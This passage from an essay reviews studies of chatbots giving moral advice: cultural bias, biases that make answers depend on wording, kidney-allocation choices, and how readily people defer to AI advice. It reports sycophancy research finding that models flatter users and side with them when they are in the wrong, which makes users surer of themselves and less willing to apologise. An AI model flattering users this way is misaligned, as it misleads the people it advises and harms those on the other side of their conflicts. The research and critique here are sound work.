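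Appiah's explanation, which Terwiesch passed on to Knowledge at Wharton from their emails, is that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Suppose a couple in a small American town in 1950 write to an advice column because their daughter wants to marry a man of another race. A columnist who gives the town's average opinion will tell them to forbid it, and the town will find her advice moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Her ratings would be just as good if the town's average opinion were admirable, so high ratings don't show whether that opinion is right.

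Averaging removes some mistakes because errors in different directions tend to cancel out, but a prejudice that most people share survives. An adviser that reliably gives the cultural average is most useful when the culture's view is right and the person asking has lost sight of it, which happens often. Someone who is furious with his brother over an inheritance may need only a calm statement of what most decent people would think. Rodríguez-López and Rueda list being too passionate or personally involved among the main reasons to seek moral advice. Such an adviser is much less useful where the culture is wrong or divided.

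The user's culture also matters. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. The study tested how well models estimate people's values, and a model could do this badly and still advise a particular person well. But a woman in Lagos who asks what she owes her parents has some reason to wonder whose values the answer reflects.

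### Catching an adviser in a contradiction

We can find some of a chatbot's wrong answers without knowing the right ones, by checking whether its answers contradict each other. Suppose Maria learns that her sister's husband is gambling away the family's savings. She asks a chatbot whether she should tell her sister, and it answers no. Her cousin, who knows the same facts, asks whether Maria should keep quiet, and it answers no again, so at least one of the answers is wrong.

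Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for errors of this kind. They first gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Nine of the dilemmas pitted self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and in these the models were more altruistic than the people. In the other thirteen, which set the benefits of an act against a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing. This tendency, which psychologists call omission bias, was stronger in the models than in people.

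A second experiment, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas and found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. People showed no such bias. In Maria's case, both biases would push the answer to "Should I tell her?" towards no. For "Should I keep quiet?", they would conflict, and the answer would depend on which was stronger. A third experiment found both biases in everyday problems adapted from Reddit posts in which people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly.

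The leaning towards "no" is a worse flaw than the preference for inaction. The preference for inaction is partly defensible, because many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and an adviser who agreed with them would often recommend inaction. But this defence covers only part of the finding, since the models preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The leaning towards "no" has no defence. It fails the first test, and readers who see each answer only once would never notice it.

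Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to chatbot training by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version that its developer had trained to be a chatbot showed them. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did one that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Developers commonly use people's ratings of a model's answers in chatbot training. Maier concludes that such ratings aren't enough to detect or prevent biases like these, which weakens any argument that uses further ratings as evidence that the advice is good.

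Other researchers have found similar instability. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), models' moral verdicts shifted when the experimenters merely relabelled the options. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) put two dilemmas to GPT-4o and o1-mini, a later OpenAI model. In one, you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five; in the other, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. The two models gave very different advice, and o1-mini was more willing to sacrifice one person for five. Whether or not this was an improvement, a user who switched from GPT-4o to o1-mini would have received different advice without any new reason for it.

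Newer models have replaced every model in these experiments, so we can't tell from the results how often the latest chatbots contradict themselves. Cheung and colleagues traced the problem to training models to behave as chatbots. Developers still do this, but they may have corrected the problem. Anyone can do a rough check by asking a chatbot the same question both ways round.

### Close calls

A good adviser should also notice when a decision is close. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine models chose between two imaginary patients who needed the same kidney with how people had chosen in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Newer versions have since replaced all of them.

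The models chose as people did when one patient had the stronger claim on every count, but often chose differently when the considerations conflicted. People generally gave priority to younger patients, but might still choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age and health. In other hard cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting.

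The models also hardly ever showed indecision. In one set of 14 pairs, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to about 6% of the answers from each model. This is limited evidence because it compares many people with one model answering many times, and a thoughtful person who answered 60 times would probably repeat herself too. Adding a third option, to flip a coin, gave a better measure. People chose it fairly often, but most of the models almost never did, and rewording it as "I need more information" made little difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less often than people.

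The hesitation may have been wise, since a lottery is sometimes the fairest way to choose between two equal claims. But in Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), Penn State's account of the study, Hosseini suggests that people may hesitate because "they don't want to accept agency", which is not a sign of moral insight. The study also measured agreement with people, mostly from Western countries, so it applies the first test only if most of those people were right. And it required a choice in a fixed format, whereas a chatbot in conversation might have discussed at length how hard the case was.

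Even so, anyone who wants advice on a hard case should worry that models can learn to flip the coin without learning when people do. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had not.

This matters for Rodríguez-López and Rueda's advice to consult several experts when experts disagree. A hospital that asks ten ethicists about a kidney transplant and gets a six–four split learns that the case is close. If it asks one of these models ten times, it will probably get the same answer each time, and may mistake the repetition for agreement among experts.

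### Grading the reasons

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that existing evaluations mainly test whether a model matches human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios, and they doubt that such tests are adequate for systems that will advise people or act for them.

A system's agreement with human moral verdicts can establish little about how good its advice is, as an early system called MedEthEx shows. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. For each possible response, she scored how strongly four duties applied (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that would reproduce all her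 verdicts. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A perfect score would have shown only that it imitated her well. Similarly, a benchmark that takes its answer key from a panel or a crowd measures only how well a system imitates those people.

*MoReBench* (2025) instead grades the reasoning, using criteria from people with a doctorate in moral philosophy or equivalent experience. The criteria concern what a good response should consider and what it should avoid. Some of the scenarios come from everyday life, such as what to say to a friend who has cooked you an unappealing meal. An adviser who recommends honesty and one who recommends tact could both score well if they considered the friend's feelings and the chance that she will cook the meal again. A response that gave either recommendation without considering these things would score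 badly.

This is much closer to what the second half of McConnell's definition requires. But a list of criteria rewards completeness, so a response could score well by mentioning nine relevant considerations while giving the most important one no more space than the rest. Chatbots are often unhelpful in this way. The criteria also come from philosophers, so a high score shows that a model reasons as philosophers think one should. That seems a reasonable test of a model's reasoning, but a more doubtful test of whether it can give good advice about what to do at a deathbed.

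Another part of *MoReBench* tests whether a model can reason within a given moral theory, using 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. This comes close to testing for Mintz-Woo's "weak" moral expert, who works out what follows from several positions without knowing which is correct. Such reasoning can be checked against something like an answer key, because philosophers who reject utilitarianism can still agree on much of what it implies. If tests ever show that a chatbot is a moral expert, they will probably show this weak kind of expertise first.

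### How the people who took the advice are doing

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025) comes closest to applying the second test. In a randomised trial, people talked to GPT-4o about their health, careers or relationships, and most later said they had followed its advice. A few weeks on, however, they reported no greater well-being than people who had only had a casual conversation.

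Personal and moral advice only partly overlap. Whether to leave a partner who has fallen ill is both a personal and a moral question, but how to sleep better is usually only a personal one. A trial that mixes the two kinds of question can't show how the moral advice turned out.

A user's own well-being is also a poor measure of moral advice. Daniel, for example, must decide whether to mention Ruth's old medication error in her reference. If he discloses it, he may lose a friend and feel wretched for a month, even though disclosing it may have been right. If he hides it and nothing goes wrong, he will feel fine. Measuring only his well-being ignores the effects on Ruth and the patients on her next ward, who have more at stake than he does. So the trial doesn't show that GPT-4o gives bad moral advice, but it does undermine the inference that a chatbot's advice must be doing people good if they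 like and follow it.

A trial of moral advice would need different measures. Researchers could recruit people facing a real moral decision and randomly assign them to a chatbot, a human adviser or no adviser. Some weeks later, they could ask each person whether they still endorse what they did and whether they can explain why. They would also have to ask the people affected by the decision, some of whom would refuse to answer. Such a trial would take far longer than having strangers rate letters to a newspaper.

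## When to follow moral advice, and how people follow it from an AI

Someone can get good moral advice and still handle it badly, either by ignoring it or by following it without thinking. Rodríguez-López and Rueda therefore treat whether to ask for advice and whether to follow it as separate questions. They think people should often ask, and may follow the advice as long as they don't do so blindly. Psychologists have since tested how people respond to moral advice from an AI, and their results are less encouraging than the philosophical argument.

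### When to ask

Ordinary moral rules, such as keeping promises and not lying, are enough for most days. Rodríguez-López and Rueda make exceptions for cases where rules conflict, the situation is new or the person is closely involved, and moral experts face such cases too. For example, a woman whose DNA test reveals an unknown half-brother may not know what she owes him.

In such cases, they say, people should look for advice, and failing to look may itself be a moral fault. That seems right at least about bias. A man who knows he is furious with his daughter and cuts her out of his will that evening without talking to anyone is being careless, even if she deserved it.

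They think following advice is fully autonomous when the person understands the reasons for it. Suppose an adviser points out to Daniel that the new hospital can't guard against a risk it doesn't know about. If he sees this and discloses the error, the judgement is his own, no matter who prompted it.

### Following without understanding

Moral deference is harder to defend, since the person adopts a judgement only because the adviser holds it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, summarise the case made by the philosophers Alison Hills and Robert Howell, who are among the best-known critics of deference. Someone who defers doesn't grow morally or gain understanding, and Howell adds that deferring is inauthentic and unvirtuous. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong *solely* because your priest says so, though few people would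 find it odd to believe in an exotic state of matter because a physicist says it exists. Someone who defers also can't justify her action to the people it affects, except by naming her adviser.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda accept that deference gives no understanding, but reply that doing the right thing also matters. Suppose Ruth's form is due in ten minutes, and Daniel rings a colleague whose judgement he has good reason to trust. She tells him to disclose the error, and he does, though he has no time to follow her reasons. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think that deferring like this can be wise, and that the decision to defer can be autonomous. Someone whose only moral concern was to improve his own understanding would be as much at fault as someone who didn't care about it at all.

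This is a good reply, because what is at stake for Ruth's patients matters more than Daniel's moral growth. But it only supports deferring once, under pressure, to someone with a good record, not making a habit of it. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, whose record on moral questions is much harder to establish than a colleague's.

### An adviser with nothing to defer to

Rodríguez-López and Rueda say that an AI adviser should explain the reasons for different courses of action and keep the user active. It should also take no side between moral values and manipulate people as little as possible. Users also have a duty not to defer uncritically, even to the best system.

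They think the Socratic assistant, SocrAI, makes that duty easy to fulfil. It never tells anyone "you should do X", so it offers no verdict that a user could be tempted to adopt on trust.

This is true of verdicts, but Daniel would still have to take SocrAI's word for how often nurses relapse after three years. Questions can also push people towards an answer. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot presented people with opposing political arguments in several styles. In one style, it asked reflective questions meant to help people persuade themselves. On average, people moved roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view, and this happened across the styles.

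An adviser that only asks questions is also of little use when there is no time to think, a situation in which Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend deference.

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) gives a better account of why questions help. It distinguishes between learning from an authority and learning by inspiration. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she will believe him because she trusts him. Or he can point at the window, and she will turn round and see the rain for herself. In the second case, her knowledge doesn't depend on his reliability, and it needn't even depend on his sincerity. If Rahij jokes that Sonja got the statistics wrong in her paper, and this prompts her to think back and spot a real mistake, she has learned something from a remark he didn't mean.

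This largely removes the need to settle whether a language model understands or believes what it produces, because Daniel can check a consideration for himself wherever it came from. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai conclude that developers should build moral advisors to inspire, and that Socratic ones are the most promising. But people may look only at the recommendation even when an advisor offers excellent reasons, so whether they use the reasons is an empirical question.

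### The uncle's laptop

Landes, Francis and Everett ran three studies with people in the UK using a dilemma in which you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then find that you could get $300 for it online.

In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Some read altruistic advice, for example, to keep the promise because trust is worth more than money. Others read egoistic advice, for example, to take the $300 because the uncle would probably understand. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who had read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but attributing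 the advice to him did not make it more persuasive.

In the second study, 490 people gave a first answer to the laptop dilemma or another everyday one, then tried out a system called AdviceAI on problems of their own choosing. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. For example, when one person asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma. People trusted the useless version much less, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers just as much.

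That isn't necessarily foolish, because a bad adviser can make a good point. The participants might have ignored AdviceAI's record and weighed its argument, as someone learning by inspiration would.

The third study, with 663 people, tested this. Everyone used the helpful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the egoistic option. One group read the good reasons from the first study. Another read a recommendation without reasons, plus a neutral retelling of the dilemma to add length. The last group read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

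The good reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation, although people who read them were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink. Both groups became more egoistic but on average still leaned towards keeping the promise. The absurd reasons moved people about seven points towards keeping it, but the researchers hadn't predicted this and treat it with caution. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check moral advice for obvious nonsense and defer to it if it "seems good enough".

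The conclusion is plausible, but the laptop dilemma is a weak test of it. The main reason for selling online is the extra $100, and the neutral retelling mentions both prices. So people in the "no reasons" group had already seen the main reason, and the "good" reasons added little. A fairer test would use advice that included something people were likely to have missed, such as that the uncle had already sold his own computer.

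*ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*) found much the same with a cleaner comparison. The researchers asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push the man in the footbridge dilemma. Each person first read advice for or against pushing, and the researchers deleted the argument for half of them. Among people who read ChatGPT's argument for pushing, 70% thought it right to push, compared with 27% of those who read its argument against. Without the arguments, the figures were 77% and 23%. Attributing the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor" made no significant difference.

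Krügel and colleagues think that dilemmas are unpleasant and that any advice offers an easy way out. They also suspect that people invent their reasons for following the advice afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than did those who followed identical advice from the moral advisor, as if to make up for ChatGPT's lack of authority. That may be right, but the higher ratings may also come from people who expected little of a chatbot and were pleasantly surprised.

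The experiment had no group without advice. A Japanese study, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included one and found that advice had no effect in the footbridge case, where most people were already against pushing. Advice did affect choices about whether to throw a switch, on which people without advice split about evenly. If that pattern is general, advice most influences undecided people, who are also the most likely to ask for it.

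### Distrust as a safeguard

People's distrust of AI moral advisors may not protect them from being influenced by the advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies in which people trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, even when both gave the same advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same distrust among 6,896 people in 12 countries. Yet those participants still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties rather than to the greatest overall benefit.

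People's own claims that they think independently of an AI's advice aren't very reassuring either. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, none of the people advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals. But most participants in the third laptop study also said that AdviceAI hadn't affected their answers.

None of this is unique to AI. In a dissertation with four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advice were. If people defer just as readily to a philosopher, the main new danger is that a chatbot is available to everyone at any hour.

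These studies also asked mostly about imaginary cases, and people may give up an opinion easily when they have no money or relationship at stake. Their answers can show that advice changes what people say and which features of the advice matter, but not that anyone would break a real promise because a chatbot said it was acceptable.

### Splitting £97

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and had them decide how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion.

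People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the evidence that AI advice has no effect is weak, so it may have made people slightly less generous.

Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, whereas the 12-country study found distrust of AI advisers. But these humans were strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI, so they set a much lower standard than a trusted friend or a philosopher would.

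Advice moved people in the laptop studies but not here, perhaps because real money makes people hold on to their views. Another possible reason is that Landes and colleagues chose which side the advice would take, while this AI could follow the user's lead. An adviser that mostly goes along with people has little chance to change their minds, and this AI affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged anyone outright. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers'.

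Real choices are therefore better evidence of what people will do, but this experiment covered only one kind, a decision about a small windfall. That may not resemble a decision about a parent's care, where people are less sure what they want and have more reason to listen to advice.

### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that advice which leaves people where they started can do damage by making them surer of themselves. They first measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking, in 11 language models from the GPT-4o generation. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

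Maier and colleagues make the fair objection that Reddit is unusually argumentative, so comparing models with its users exaggerates the gap between models and people. Their own comparison avoided this problem and still found a large gap.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with an AI set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict, which is another reason not to read too much into hypothetical cases.

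Everyone talked to one of the two AIs, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people more apologetic. The experiment also measured only whether people intended to apologise. Even so, this is the most worrying result for Rodríguez-López and Rueda's conditions. Users took an active part, got the advice through dialogue and made their own decisions, yet the flattering AI still made them worse judges of their own quarrels.

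The condition that an adviser should take no moral side may even make flattery more likely. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that an adviser who helps with a user's plan without questioning how she has framed it can seem to endorse the plan. They also found that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. SocrAI's tests of fact and consistency would catch some self-serving stories, but a user can be consistent, have her facts right and still be unfair to her sister. An adviser should therefore be willing to ask how things look to the sister.

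### A machine that asks questions

*Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments at Stanford, with 5,000 participants, that come closest to testing the design Rodríguez-López and Rueda prefer. A language model held Socratic dialogues with some participants about divisive American policies. The registration that appears to cover the first experiment, Braley (2025), *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, specifies that the model should ask open questions and give no answers or opinions of its own. Other participants wrote a reflective paragraph, or used an AI that helped them manage their emotions or corrected their grammar.

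The Socratic dialogue did more than these alternatives to moderate extreme positions on whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns. In the second experiment, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, people with extreme views became more moderate after the dialogue than those who only had their grammar corrected. The dialogue group also gave more money to causes associated with the other party, so the effect extended to their behavior.

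This is encouraging, but becoming more moderate isn't the same as improving morally. An abolitionist in 1850 who became more moderate about slavery would have been making a mistake. SocrAI's inventors would also expect the dialogues to improve people's arguments, since improving users' reasoning is the main purpose of a Socratic assistant, but the arguments got no better. The dialogues did get people to consider more perspectives they had overlooked, which is part of helping them see their moral reasons and which the flattering AI failed to do.

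Participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups. This is limited evidence of autonomy, because people who defer to an AI may also feel that they decided for themselves.

### Losing the skill

Someone who regularly lets an AI settle her moral questions might gradually lose the ability to settle them herself. Rodríguez-López and Rueda discuss a version of this worry, that taking advice could turn people into "moral cripples", and dismiss it as an empirical claim with no supporting data. They add that people might learn from the advice instead, but they give no data for that either.

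Landes, Voinea and Uszkai take moral deskilling more seriously. They think people who rely on unexplained recommendations could get worse at moral decisions for lack of practice. Their evidence is an analogy with GPS, whose constant users lose some of their ability to find their way. The analogy is a problem for Rodríguez-López and Rueda, who end their paper by comparing SocrAI to a GPS. Convenience may justify losing a sense of direction, but Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that no new skill could make up for losing the ability to judge morally.

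Navigation data can't show that the same thing happens in ethics. The newer experiments suggest that people often accept a moral recommendation without making much use of the reasons, which is some evidence of the first step. They don't show the second step, a decline in people's own judgement. A single session can reveal an immediate change of mind, but a skill would fade over months of use, and researchers would have to test people again without the AI to detect the loss.

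The Stanford experiments came closest to this by following up after one month. Some of the moderation had lasted, but there was little sign of it on issues that people hadn't discussed with the AI. If Socratic questioning trained a general skill, we would expect more of the effect to carry over to those issues. But one short dialogue is very little training, and a student who had attended a single ethics seminar might do no better.
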